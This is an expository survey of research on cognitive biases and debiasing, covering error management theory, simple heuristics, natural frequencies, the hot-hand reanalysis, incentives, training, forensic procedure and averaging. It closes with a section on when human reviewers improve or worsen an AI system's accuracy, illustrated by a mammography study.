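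McKay and Efferson (2010) point out in *The Subtleties of Error Management* that even small inequalities between the costs of the two errors matter. The probability threshold for acting drops from 50% to 33% when a miss goes from being as costly as a false alarm to twice as costly, but only from 9% to 5% when it goes from ten times as costly to twenty.

People respond strongly to the costs of error. In an experiment reported in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020), 670 people guessed whether a hidden state was red or blue. Red had a one in three chance, and each person saw a hint that was right 60% of the time. Even a red hint raises the chance of red only to 43%, so when both errors cost the same, someone with only the hint should always guess blue. Participants guessed red 16.9% of the time.

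When missing red cost twice as much as missing blue, participants guessed red 58.8% of the time. Guessing red now pays whenever the chance of red is above 33%, so it pays to follow the hint, which is red about 47% of the time. Someone who follows the hints will be wrong 40% of the time, compared with 33% for someone who always guesses blue, but will earn more money. An observer who counted only errors might call following the hints a bias towards red, although it requires no false belief.

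### Error management theory

Haselton and Buss (2003), in *Biases in Social Judgment*, argue that some biases are not flaws. According to their error management theory, if one kind of error consistently did more harm to survival and reproduction than the other over many generations, natural selection should have favoured minds that tend to make the less harmful kind.

In *The Paranoid Optimist*, Haselton and Nettle (2006) apply the theory to many findings. People judge a sound that is getting louder to be closer than an equally distant sound that is fading, which gives them more time to move away. A single bout of sickness after a meal can create a lasting aversion to the food. Other omnivorous animals also learn such aversions, but vampire bats, which drink fresh blood from live hosts and so face little risk from spoiled food, do not. In experiments that paired pictures with electric shocks,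 people overestimated how often the shocks came with snakes and spiders, but not with flowers, mushrooms or even damaged electrical outlets.

McKay and Efferson object that when one error does more harm than another, this justifies biased action, not biased belief. The walker can be 99% sure she sees a stick and leap anyway. Someone in the path of a moving object does best to estimate its arrival time correctly and then move early. Haselton and Nettle blur this distinction because they treat anyone who acts as if something were true as believing it.

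According to McKay and Efferson, a biased belief can be adaptive only if some constraint rules out accurate ones. For example, if the brain circuitry for accurately estimating when something will happen requires too many resources, it is better to estimate too early than too late. Johnson (2013) likewise describes biases as the best way to manage errors under cognitive and evolutionary constraints. The adaptive explanation then depends on cognitive limits, so researchers have to show what those limits are. In *The Evolution of Misbelief*, McKay and Dennett do accept positive illusions, such as an inflated view of one's own abilities, as one family of false beliefs that are adaptive in themselves.

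The shock experiments withstand the objection better than most of the evidence, because people misjudged a frequency and the mistake did not protect them. If they had made it simply because they expected snakes to go with unpleasant things, they should also have expected shocks from a damaged outlet.

The theory's best-known application is more doubtful. Haselton and Buss argued that men lost more by missing a chance to reproduce than by being rejected, so they should overestimate women's sexual interest. In a 1982 study by Abbey, men watching a conversation saw more sexual intent in the woman than women watching it did. *Evidence of systematic bias in sexual over- and underperception of naturally occurring events* (2014), a replication with 308 Norwegian students, strongly supported the theory's main predictions about misreading sexual interest.

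Lee, Sidari and colleagues (2019), in *Sex differences in misperceptions of sexual interest*, looked for other explanations of why men perceive more sexual interest than women do. They had 1,226 students go on three-minute speed dates, then rate their own interest in each partner and the interest they thought the partner had in them. After allowing for the partner's actual interest, men perceived 0.44 points more interest than women did on a seven-point scale. The difference fell to 0.03 when the analysis included the raters' own interest, their openness to casual sex and how attractive they thought they were. Raters' guesses followed their own interest much more closely than their partner's actual interest.

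Men may therefore just feel more interest on average and assume that other people feel as they do. Natural selection could have produced the bias this way, but the results give little reason to believe that men have a special mechanism for misreading women.

### How simple rules can beat complex ones

A habit of judgement can also suit an environment because of what people can learn there. Gigerenzer has done the most to develop the idea of ecological rationality, which holds that a way of judging is rational if it succeeds in the environment where people use it. Its defenders claim that a rule can succeed because it ignores information.

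Suppose a commuter wants to predict how long each of two routes will take. They average 30 and 34 minutes, and single trips vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. She could keep a separate average for each route or use one average for all her trips. The shared average is centred on 32 minutes, so it has a bias of 2 for each route, but it draws on twice as many trips and so has half the variance. Adding bias² to variance gives the mean squared error:

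| Trips on each route | Separate averages | One shared average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 + 20 = 20 | 4 + 10 = 14 |
| 25 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 4 + 2 = 6 |

The cruder method predicts better with up to 12 trips on each route. This is an example of the bias-variance trade-off. A flexible method can fit the real differences between cases, but on a small sample it also fits random variation.

The example doesn't show that simplicity beats good statistics. If she knew roughly how much such routes differ, she could move each route's average about 70% of the way towards the shared one. With five trips on each route, this would reduce the error to about 12.9. She also can't use the shared average to tell which route is quicker.

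With real data, ignoring some of the evidence can improve predictions. To judge which of two cities is larger, a rule called take-the-best starts with the most reliable clue, such as whether one is a capital, and works through the others in order until one separates the cities. It ignores the remaining clues. In 1999 Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared this rule with multiple regression, which weighs every clue, on 20 sets of data about cities and other subjects. On the cases used to fit the methods, regression was right 77% of the time and take-the-best 75%. On new cases, regression fell to 68% and take-the-best to 71%.

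Investors face a more extreme version of the problem. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal found in 2009 that none of 14 sophisticated models consistently did better than dividing money equally among the available assets. With 25 assets, they estimated that the standard method would need about 3,000 months of data to outperform an equal split.

In a 2003 experiment, Newell and Shanks tested whether people use such rules by charging them for clues. Many kept buying clues after they had enough to decide by take-the-best.

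### Counts in place of percentages

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argued that people fail at problems like Eddy's mammogram question partly because percentages are a recent invention. Someone who learns from experience meets cases one at a time and can count them. Natural frequencies preserve these counts. For example, of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of those test positive, while 95 of the other 990 also test positive. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer. The counts already include the base rate, so people don't need to consider it separately. Stating the problem as percentages of a group of women should not help, because it requires the same calculation as probabilities.

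In one study, 60 students in Salzburg worked on 15 problems that gave figures as either percentages or counts. A solution counted as Bayesian only if the answer was right to the nearest percentage point and the student's written working showed a valid method. With the usual three figures, students solved 16% of the problems when the figures were percentages and 46% when they were counts. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) report that physicians also benefited, getting 46% of answers correct with counts and 10% with probabilities. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* (Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues, 2015) reports a benefit in harder problems too, such as those with more than one test.

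Other experiments found much lower success rates. McDowell and Jacobs set out to reconcile twenty years of research in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective* (2016). In their full 2017 meta-analysis, natural frequencies raised the average share of correct answers from 4% to 24%. The Salzburg students may have done better because they worked hard, spending an average of nearly five minutes on each problem in the first session.

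Even after a sixfold improvement, three quarters of people still fail. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, found that many of them convert the counts back into percentages and then fail at the harder calculation. Weber and colleagues blame schooling, because German pupils spend years solving such problems with probabilities and rarely use natural frequencies.

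The benefit of using counts does not prove that evolution prepared people to handle them. In *Ecological rationality or nested sets*, Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer compare this explanation with a simpler one, that counts make it easier to see that one group lies inside another. If people had an evolved, automatic ability to handle counts, their success should depend little on how analytically they think. Sirota and colleagues found that differences in analytical thinking predict success, which fits the simpler explanation better.

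### Do the illusions disappear?

From 1991, Gigerenzer argued that base-rate neglect, the conjunction fallacy and overconfidence disappear when people judge frequencies instead of single events. He also argued that a judgement about a single event can't violate probability theory, because one school of statisticians applies the theory only to long-run frequencies.

Kahneman and Tversky (1996) replied in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* that this misrepresented their work. Only two of the twelve biases in their 1974 article concerned the probability of single events. Anchoring, one of the other ten, distorts estimates of quantities.

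Kahneman and Tversky agreed that counts reduce the conjunction fallacy, and had shown it themselves in 1983. When they asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of people gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked how many of 100 men were in each group, only 25% made that mistake. They thought that counts help people notice that the second group is part of the first. If so, counts should not help people who see only one of the two questions.

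To test this, they asked students to imagine 1,000 women like Linda. One group estimated how many were bank tellers, and its median answer was in the range 13 to 20. Another estimated how many were feminist bank tellers, and its median was "more than 50". The groups had only about 30 students each, but Chandrashekar and colleagues later found the same pattern in a much larger sample.

Learning from cases doesn't always correct base-rate neglect. Kahneman and Tversky cite an experiment by Gluck and Bower in which people diagnosed 250 patients one at a time and learned the right answer after each. One disease was three times as common as the other, yet people later made estimates as if the two were equally common.

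May found that psychology students were overconfident in their individual answers but underestimated how many they had got right. They answered 72% of questions correctly with an average confidence of 81%, but when asked for a frequency, they estimated that they had got only 63% right.

Kahneman and Tversky also rejected the claim that there is no standard for judging single events. They argued that a patient whose surgeon is 99% confident can reasonably complain on learning that such confidence proves right only 75% of the time. This is a good reply because people use these numbers to make decisions. Gigerenzer's claim that the illusions disappear was too strong, but both sides accepted that the form of a question can greatly change how well people answer it.

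### Reasoning for an audience

In 2011 the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed that human reasoning evolved mainly to help people persuade others and evaluate others' arguments. If so, it makes sense for people to look only for reasons that support their own side, because an opponent will supply the objections. The same habit misleads people who reason alone, because nobody objects. The theory predicts that people will examine other people's arguments more critically than their own, and that groups will reason better than individuals if their members disagree but all want the right answer.

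Wason's selection task provides some of the best evidence for this. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. The correct choice is E and 7, but most people choose E and 4, or E alone. In 1998 Moshman and Geil found that 9% of people solved the task alone, compared with 75% of groups of five or six. If groups succeeded only when they included someone who could have solved it alone, about 40% would have succeeded. Discussion must have helped some groups find an answer that none of their members would have found alone.

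Trouche and colleagues tested the prediction about laziness in 2016. People solved reasoning problems and justified their answers, then evaluated answers and arguments that were presented as other people's, though one was their own. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to reject it if it was wrong.

Other evidence fits the theory less well. The students who read about capital punishment judged other people's studies more harshly when they disliked the conclusions, so people are not always fair judges of what others tell them. Groups also waste information. In "hidden profile" experiments, each member knows different facts, and the group can identify the best option only by pooling them. Lu, Yuan and McLeod concluded in a 2012 meta-analysis that such groups were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members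 all had every fact. They mostly discussed what everyone already knew. (Groups of like-minded people often become more extreme after discussion, but Mercier and Sperber expect this, because nobody in such a group raises objections.)

A simpler explanation for the success of groups is that a person working alone has trouble thinking of a second hypothesis, and other people can supply one. This would make discussion useful whether reasoning evolved for persuasion, for solving problems or for both. The experiments are good evidence about when reasoning works, but much weaker evidence about why it evolved.

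### When the researchers were wrong

Basketball fans believe in the "hot hand", the idea that a player who has just scored several times is more likely to score again. In 1985 Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky tested this with professional games and with college players who each took about 100 shots. The college players did about as well after three misses in a row as after three hits. The researchers concluded that the hot hand was an illusion, and for thirty years the belief was a standard example of people seeing patterns in random events.

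The economists Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo then found a mistake in the standard. Suppose someone flips a fair coin three times and works out what share of the flips that come straight after a heads are also heads:

| Sequence | Flips after a heads | Share that are heads |
|---|---|---|
| HHH | 2 | 100% |
| HHT | 2 | 50% |
| HTH | 1 | 0% |
| HTT | 1 | 0% |
| THH | 1 | 100% |
| THT | 1 | 0% |
| TTH | 0 | none to count |
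| TTT | 0 | none to count |

All eight sequences of three flips are equally likely. In six of them, at least one flip follows heads, and the share of those flips that land heads averages 2.5 ÷ 6, or about 42%, although the coin is fair. Pooling the flips that follow heads across all the sequences gives four heads out of eight, the expected 50%. The averages differ because heads that follow heads tend to occur together in the same sequence. HHH contains two of them but gets the same weight as HTT, where the only flip after heads is tails.

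The 1985 study had averaged over players in the same way. For a player who makes half of 100 shots and has no hot hand, the expected hit rate after three hits is about 8 percentage points lower than after three misses. The college players' rate was about 3 points higher after three hits than after three misses, so the corrected difference was more than 10 points in favour of the hot hand.

Fans may still exaggerate the effect of streaks. In the original survey, they expected a player who makes half of his shots to make 61% after a hit and 42% after a miss, which is a large difference for a single shot. But they were right that streaks can be informative. The researchers had made the kind of mistake that Fiedler attributes to people in general, analysing a sample carefully without noticing how their selection method had changed it.

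### How to test whether a bias is adaptive

Haselton and Nettle begin their article with two proverbs, "Better safe than sorry" and "Nothing ventured, nothing gained". Error management theory can accommodate both, which makes it easy to misuse. A researcher who finds that people are too cautious can suppose that missed threats were costly for their ancestors, or suppose the same of missed opportunities if people turn out to be too bold. To avoid this, researchers have to estimate the costs from separate evidence and predict the direction of the bias before they measure it.

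Researchers also have to separate a biased belief from a sensible response to present costs. Wilke and Barrett came close to doing this in 2009, when they had people search for fruit and other resources on a computer and predict whether each attempt would succeed. People guessed as if there were streaks, although the sequences were random, and Wilke and Barrett suggested that this habit had helped human ancestors find food that grows in clumps. Both kinds of error cost the same, so unequal costs can't explain the result. But McKay and Efferson point out that no way of guessing a random sequence is better than any other, so participants lost nothing by betting on streaks and may not have believed in them.

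McKay and Efferson suggest using sequences in which a hit makes another hit less likely. People who learn accurately would start to bet against streaks, while people with a fixed expectation of streaks would keep losing money. Another option is to tell participants that exactly half of 100 attempts will succeed. If the first two attempts succeed, the chance that the third will too is 48 ÷ 98, or 49%, so betting on a streak is a mistake, though it loses little money on average.

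Researchers can also add a cue that would have mattered to people's ancestors but has no effect on the payoffs. In the experiment with red and blue states, Efferson and colleagues tested the theory that people are too quick to suspect hidden agents because overlooking an enemy was once dangerous. For some participants, the instructions described gains and losses in the red state as rewards and punishments from an unnamed "we". This wording had no detectable effect on how often participants guessed red, whereas doubling the cost of missing red more than tripled how often they guessed it. A few words on a screen may be too weak a cue to trigger that suspicion, so the result counts only modestly against the theory.

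Even if people keep betting on streaks at a loss, they could have learned the habit during their own lives rather than inherited it, since shops and fruit trees are clumped too. Comparing species can help separate inheritance from learning, but only if the theory predicts which species should lack the bias. It does for food aversions, because a vampire bat's diet alone is enough to tell us that an aversion would be of little use to it.

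## Whether ability, incentives, training and procedure remove bias

Besides comparing species, researchers can look for the source of a bias by trying to remove it and seeing what works. If an error disappears when people have more money at stake, they could have avoided it but weren't trying hard enough. If it disappears once someone explains a rule to people, they either didn't know the rule or didn't see that it applied. Such evidence needs some care because a remedy can work without addressing the cause, as aspirin does for a headache.

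### Ability

*On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) reports seven studies in which many biases, including the conjunction fallacy, anchoring and base-rate neglect, had no correlation with cognitive ability. Neither did myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence and produce arguments in favour of one's own opinion. These results suggest that biases don't come only from limits on computation, because if they did, people who do well on intelligence tests should be less biased.

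In a further experiment, Stanovich and West found that other errors did become rarer with ability, including a common mistake on Wason's four-card task and probability matching, which means guessing each outcome as often as it occurs. If a light is red 70% of the time and green 30%, at random, someone who guesses in those proportions will be right on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of guesses, while someone who always guesses red will be right on 70%. Abler people were also less prone to belief bias, where people accept an argument as valid because they believe its conclusion.

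The instructions may explain why abler people show less belief bias but no less myside bias. In a typical test of belief bias, the experimenter tells people to assume that everything people smoke is good for them, and asks whether it follows that cigarettes are. People know that they have to set their opinions aside, and abler people are better at doing so. In tests of myside bias, people aren't told to do this. For example, one group of American students read that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and 78% thought the United States should ban it. Another group read the same about the Ford Explorer, and only 51% thought Germany should ban it. The gap was no smaller among the more intelligent students. Intelligence seems to help people set their opinions aside once they know they need to, but not to notice when they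 need to.

The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* limits the claim to university samples and, for many of the classic biases, to experiments where each person sees only one version of a problem. Students vary less in ability than the public does. When each person sees one version, researchers can't measure any individual's bias, so they can only check whether the gap between the groups shrinks as ability rises, and detecting that takes many participants. *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne, 2021) cites several studies in which people with higher fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, also did better on tests of rationality. So ability probably reduces bias overall, though it does little to reduce myside bias.

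Researchers can also use people's understanding of a rule to test whether it is the right standard for judging their answers. Stanovich and West (1999), in *Discrepancies Between Normative and Descriptive Models of Decision Making*, started from the principle that people who understand a rule better should follow it more often. If careful thinkers still reject a rule after hearing the arguments for and against it, the experimenter may have chosen the wrong one.

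### The bias blind spot

People tend to see more bias in others than in themselves. In 2012 West, Meserve and Stanovich found that this bias blind spot was, if anything, larger among more cognitively sophisticated people. A New Yorker article said this meant that clever people are more biased in general. But the LessWrong post *the new yorker article on cognitive biases* points out that West and colleagues had written that most biases become less common as ability rises.

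People who claim to be less biased than others mostly aren't. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, tested 56 analysts who had helped a European government assess national risks, along with 116 master's students. Both groups rated themselves less biased than the average person, but these ratings barely correlated with how often they chose evidence that could only confirm a hypothesis. One explanation is that people look for bias by introspection, which shows them their conclusions but not how they reached them. Employers therefore can't find unbiased analysts by asking people how biased they are, and the people who most need training may not volunteer for it.

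### Very large payments

Economists have often suspected that people make these mistakes because experiments give them no reason to think hard. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Biases* with 1,236 students in Nairobi. Some could earn a standard bonus of 130 Kenyan shillings for a correct answer, and others could earn 13,000, which was more than their median monthly income.

The students worked about 39% longer for the larger bonus. Their accuracy hardly changed:

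| Task | Correct with standard bonus | Change with large bonus (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer | 38% | +9.9 |
| Base-rate problems in percentages | 11% | −2.7 |
| Base-rate problems in counts | 25% | +7.5 |
| Four-card task, numbers and colours | 19% | −4.8 |
| Four-card task, legal drinking age | 59% | +2.8 |

Only the improvement on the puzzles was statistically significant. The results rule out gains of more than about four points on the two abstract tasks, but gains of up to 18 points on base-rate problems stated in counts and 14 points on the drinking-age task remain possible. We therefore can't conclude that money has no effect on the easier versions.

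Anchoring didn't decrease either. Each student calculated an anchor from a digit of their phone number and their year of birth, then estimated quantities such as how many minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter. Each extra point on the anchor raised estimates by about half a point under both bonuses. Because the students had calculated the anchor from their own details, they couldn't mistake it for a hint, as people might have done in the Many Labs experiments.

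Before seeing the results, 68 researchers and students of experimental economics had predicted that the larger bonus would improve performance by about 25%. They probably overestimated how much effort can achieve. In one of the puzzles, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10, but a quick check shows that the total would then be 120. An answer of 80% to the mammogram problem can't be checked so easily. Across all the tasks, an extra minute of work was associated with only about one more correct answer in a hundred, and the students who did the tasks were about equally confident under both bonuses.

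This is good evidence that laziness isn't the main cause of base-rate neglect or anchoring. High stakes may still help in ordinary life, where people with a month's income at risk can take a week to decide or ask someone who knows. The evidence also doesn't show whether money can overcome motivated reasoning, since nobody has a reason to want a particular answer about light from the Sun.

### Training

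In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) tested a computer game that led players to make errors and then explained them. Players searched for a missing neighbour and made judgements along the way. After each level, experts explained three biases, and players got practice problems and feedback on their own decisions. Other people watched a half-hour video about the same biases, with no practice or feedback.

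The first experiment covered the bias blind spot, confirmation bias (seeking and interpreting evidence in favour of a hypothesis) and explaining behaviour by character when circumstances could explain it. The second covered anchoring, representativeness and assuming that other people think as one does oneself. These are the average changes in bias scores:

| | Immediately | Two or three months later |
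|---|---|---|
| First game | −46% | −35% |
| First video | −19% | −20% |
| Second game | −32% | −24% |
| Second video | −26% | −19% |

The first game reduced confirmation bias by 1.09 standard deviations immediately, and the reduction was still 0.58 after eight weeks. The game taught only three of the six forms of confirmation bias in the test, but the improvement on the other three lasted at least as well, so players may have learned something general. But everyone in these experiments received some training, so part of the improvement could come from having taken a similar test before. The comparison between game and video is sounder because Morewedge and colleagues randomly assigned people to one or the other.

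A harder test is whether people use the training when nobody reminds them of it. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) gave the first game to business students in Paris, who also had to solve a case about a racing team in one of their courses. The team stood to gain a lot by racing, but its engine might fail. One graph showed the temperatures at which engines had failed, and another showed the temperatures of races without a failure. Students had to compare the two to see that the engine was almost certain to fail in that day's cold.

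Of the 182 students who had already played the game, 58.8% chose to race, compared with 72.2% of the 108 who had not, a reduction of about a fifth (the 29% in the paper's abstract doesn't match these shares). The students had picked their own training dates, and those who trained early also scored higher on a test of reflective thinking, but the difference remained after allowing for this. Among students who trained within three days of the case, 48% of those who trained before it chose to race, compared with 73% of those who trained after it. This is encouraging, but overall most of the trained students still made the wrong choice, and a randomised trial would be more convincing.

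Training can still help experienced people. Heerma van Voss and colleagues gave their analysts and students a 40-minute session that used the same racing case, and confirmation bias fell by similar amounts in both groups. But they tested everyone the same day and had no untrained group. The analysts still gave the biased answer to at least 35% of the questions.

A whole course may achieve more. Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, compared 113 students in a critical thinking class with 284 in other philosophy classes. The teacher introduced each rule with a case so easy that students accepted it, then spent the rest of the semester on cases where they tended to forget it. One rule was to ignore money already spent. At the start, both groups rated past spending as a fairly strong reason to continue a project, about 5.4 on a seven-point scale.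 By the end, the trained students rated it 1.4, while the other students' rating hadn't changed.

Sixteen months later, the trained students still did better on four of the five rules, by roughly 0.6 to 1.5 standard deviations. However, only 28 of them answered this last survey, students had chosen their own classes, and one of the researchers had taught the course. If the result holds up, the students' earlier mistakes probably came from failing to recognise when a rule applied, since they readily agreed with each rule when they first met it.

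The average effect of training is smaller than these studies suggest. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covered 54 randomised trials with students and found an average improvement of 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a typical student past about 60% of untrained students. The reviewers judged that every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias in its methods. Representativeness seemed hard to overcome, although it had fallen more than any other bias in the second game experiment. According to the University of Queensland's *Change my mind* (2025), training on a range of biases helped most.

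Few researchers have checked whether the effects of interventions to reduce bias last or carry over to other tasks. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) found only 12 studies that adequately tested people after two weeks or more, and only one of these adequately tested transfer to different tasks.

### Considering the opposite

If people mainly fail to notice that they need a correction, building the correction into the task may help. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the experiment in which supporters and opponents of capital punishment read two conflicting studies. Students asked to be as objective and unbiased as possible judged the studies as one-sidedly as students given no such instruction. Other students had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged a study the same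 way if it had reached the opposite result. Their ratings no longer favoured their own side.

The students who tried to be fair apparently thought they already were. Thinking about a specific alternative did help, just as imagining the opposite search term halved the gap in beliefs between people who saw different search results. This points to a cognitive limit, but it doesn't rule out motive, since people may fail to think of the alternative because they want a particular conclusion.

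*‘Belief-Consistent Information Processing’ vs. ‘Coherence-Based Reasoning’* (2024), a short paper for intelligence analysts, recommends considering the opposite of what one believes. Following Oeberst and Imhoff, it warns that thinking harder in the usual way may only strengthen a bias.

The technique can also backfire. In 2002 Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker had people read about the war between the British and the Gurkhas and list either two or ten ways it could have ended differently. Those asked for ten showed more hindsight bias. They probably found it hard to think of ten, and took the difficulty as a sign that the war could hardly have ended any other way.

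### Keeping irrelevant information from forensic examiners

Another procedure is to keep misleading information away from the person making the judgment. In 2006 the psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match years before. The researchers said the prints came from the case in which the FBI had wrongly linked an American lawyer to the Madrid train bombings. Three examiners now said their prints didn't match, one couldn't decide and one still called them a match.

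Fingerprint examiners sometimes change their decisions even without a misleading story. In 2012, Ulery and colleagues found that examiners who saw the same prints again after about seven months repeated 89% of their match decisions. At that rate, four out of five examiners would change their decisions by chance less than once in a thousand times. The sample was tiny, but the misleading story they were told is the most likely explanation for the changes.

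In 2011 Dror and Greg Hampikian reported a similar result with DNA. Analysts in a rape case, who knew that another man had testified against the suspect, concluded that the suspect could have contributed to a mixed sample. Dror and Hampikian gave the same data to 17 other analysts without telling them about the case. One agreed, four couldn't decide and 12 excluded the suspect.

An examiner who lets a confession or a witness influence her report can cause the court to count that evidence twice, because the court will also hear it directly. This is true even though Bayes' rule requires anyone judging guilt to use such evidence. Suppose that guilt and innocence start out equally likely, a confession multiplies the odds of guilt by 4, and the fingerprints alone multiply them by 10. The correct odds are 40 to 1. If the examiner lets the confession influence her and reports the prints as if they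 multiplied the odds by 40, the court will multiply by 4 again and reach 160 to 1.

Some laboratories therefore have examiners record what they see in the crime-scene print before they look at the suspect's, and learn about the rest of the case later or not at all. These procedures don't require anyone to notice or resist a bias. The evidence that case information sways examiners is better than the evidence on how much the procedures improve accuracy in real cases.

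### Structured methods in intelligence analysis

Intelligence agencies have tried to make analysts consider alternatives by giving them set procedures. The best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst lists every plausible hypothesis, marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each of them, and favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

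In 2008 Lehner and colleagues found that analysis of competing hypotheses reduced confirmation bias in weighing evidence, but only among people with no experience of intelligence analysis. In 2019 Dhami, Belton and Mandel randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not. Those who used it skipped some of the steps. The evidence that it made them less biased was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent and less accurate.

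The method makes people list alternatives, which should help, but it leaves out much of what Bayes' rule requires, including base rates. Evidence consistent with two hypotheses may still be ten times as likely under one as under the other, and marking it "consistent" with both doesn't record the difference. Chang, Berdini and colleagues also point out that biases can run in both directions, so a technique that makes overconfident analysts more cautious may make cautious ones too timid.

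### Averaging independent judgements

Averaging doesn't require anyone to reason better. If n people judge the same quantity with the same bias, and their other errors are independent, then

mean squared error of the average = bias² + variance ÷ n

Suppose that valuers price houses 10,000 too high on average, and that their valuations of the same house have a standard deviation of 20,000. In thousands:

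| Valuers | Bias² | Variance ÷ n | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 100 | 100 | 4 | 104 |

Averaging four valuers' estimates removes most of the error that averaging can remove. Hiring more valuers will never bring the error below 100, because they all price the house too high. Similarly, averaging the answers of Eddy's physicians would put the chance of cancer at about 75%, almost ten times the correct figure. Averaging can reduce bias only when people err in opposite directions, as a buyer's valuer and a seller's valuer might.

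The improvement also shows how much of the error was noise. Suppose a firm knew only that its error fell from 500 to 200 when it averaged four valuers' estimates. Averaging four estimates removes three quarters of the variance. Since the error fell by 300, the variance must have been 400 and the squared bias 100.

Averaging can improve even one person's estimates. In 2008 Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people the same factual questions twice. The average of two guesses made three weeks apart was more accurate than either guess alone, and the gain was about a third as large as the gain from adding another person's guess. This fits the idea that people answer from small samples of what they know. But averaging helps much less when people share information or hear each other's answers first.

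### Matching remedies to sources

The evidence for these remedies varies in strength, and some could belong in more than one row. The table includes noise as well as the three sources of bias.

| Source of error | Remedies with some evidence | Remedies that failed or did little |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive limits | Considering the opposite; pointing out missing evidence; training with practice and feedback; withholding irrelevant case information | Very large payments, except on puzzles with an easy check; the analysis of competing hypotheses (mixed results) |
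| Motives | Considering the opposite; discussion among people who disagree but want the right answer | Asking people to be fair; higher intelligence |
| Adaptation to other conditions | Counts in place of percentages, though the reason they help is in dispute; broader search results by default | Learning from 250 cases with feedback, which did not correct base-rate neglect |
| Noise | Averaging independent judgements | The analysis of competing hypotheses, which may add inconsistency |

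## How people accept or reject an AI system's recommendation

A radiologist who studies a mammogram and then sees an AI system's verdict has two judgements of the same case. When they differ, she usually has to choose one, and she can rely on the system too much or too little. Automation bias means giving an automated system's output more weight than its reliability and the other evidence warrant. One form of the opposite error is algorithm aversion, trusting an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate.

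Someone who follows an AI system's wrong advice isn't necessarily showing automation bias. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions a radiologist is right 80% of the time and the system 90%, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, the odds that the system is right are 0.9 × 0.2 to 0.1 × 0.8, or 9 to 4. If she has no other evidence about which is right, she should follow the system every time. That makes the best use of its advice, even though she will be wrong whenever it is, including in cases she would have got right alone.

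### When review improves on the system

Let a be the share of cases that the system gets right, h the share of its errors that a human reviewer corrects, and f the share of its right answers that she wrongly overturns. After review, the accuracy is

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)h

Subtracting a gives the change that the reviewer makes, which is (1 − a)h − af. Review therefore raises accuracy only if

(1 − a)h > af

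Suppose the system is right 90% of the time, and the reviewer corrects half of its errors and overturns 5% of its right answers. In 1,000 cases, she corrects 50 of the 100 errors but overturns 45 of the 900 right answers, so accuracy rises by only half a percentage point.

It becomes harder for a reviewer to raise accuracy as the system improves. The condition is equivalent to h ÷ f > a ÷ (1 − a), so the reviewer's h must be more than 9 times her f at 90% accuracy and more than 49 times at 98%. If the reviewer in the example kept the same h and f with a 98% accurate system, then in 1,000 cases she would correct 10 errors but change 49 right answers to wrong ones, lowering accuracy from 98% to 94.1%.

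This is Bayes' rule again. The odds that the system is wrong start at (1 − a) to a, and an override is evidence with a likelihood ratio of h ÷ f (if every override of a wrong answer corrects it). Review helps only if the system is more likely to be wrong than right when the reviewer overrides it. A reviewer who is no more accurate than the system overall can still meet this condition if she has information the system lacks, for example that the shadow on the image is a scar from an old operation.

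The condition gives all errors equal weight. If the errors she corrects do ten times as much harm as the ones she introduces, the ratio she needs at 98% accuracy drops from 49 to 4.9. A reviewer can therefore lower accuracy and still reduce total harm.

### Radiologists with wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for classifying what a breast image shows. Each mammogram came with a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

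| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Implied accuracy on the 40 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column weights the two middle columns by the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions. A radiologist who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%, so the first two groups would have done better by copying, and the third about as well. Most of them followed too many wrong suggestions and also rejected about a fifth of the right ones. Some of those rejections may be ordinary disagreement about how to use the scale. For the very experienced readers, h was 2.6 times f. That ratio is high enough to improve a system that is right less than 72% of the time, but far too low to improve one that is right 90% of the time.

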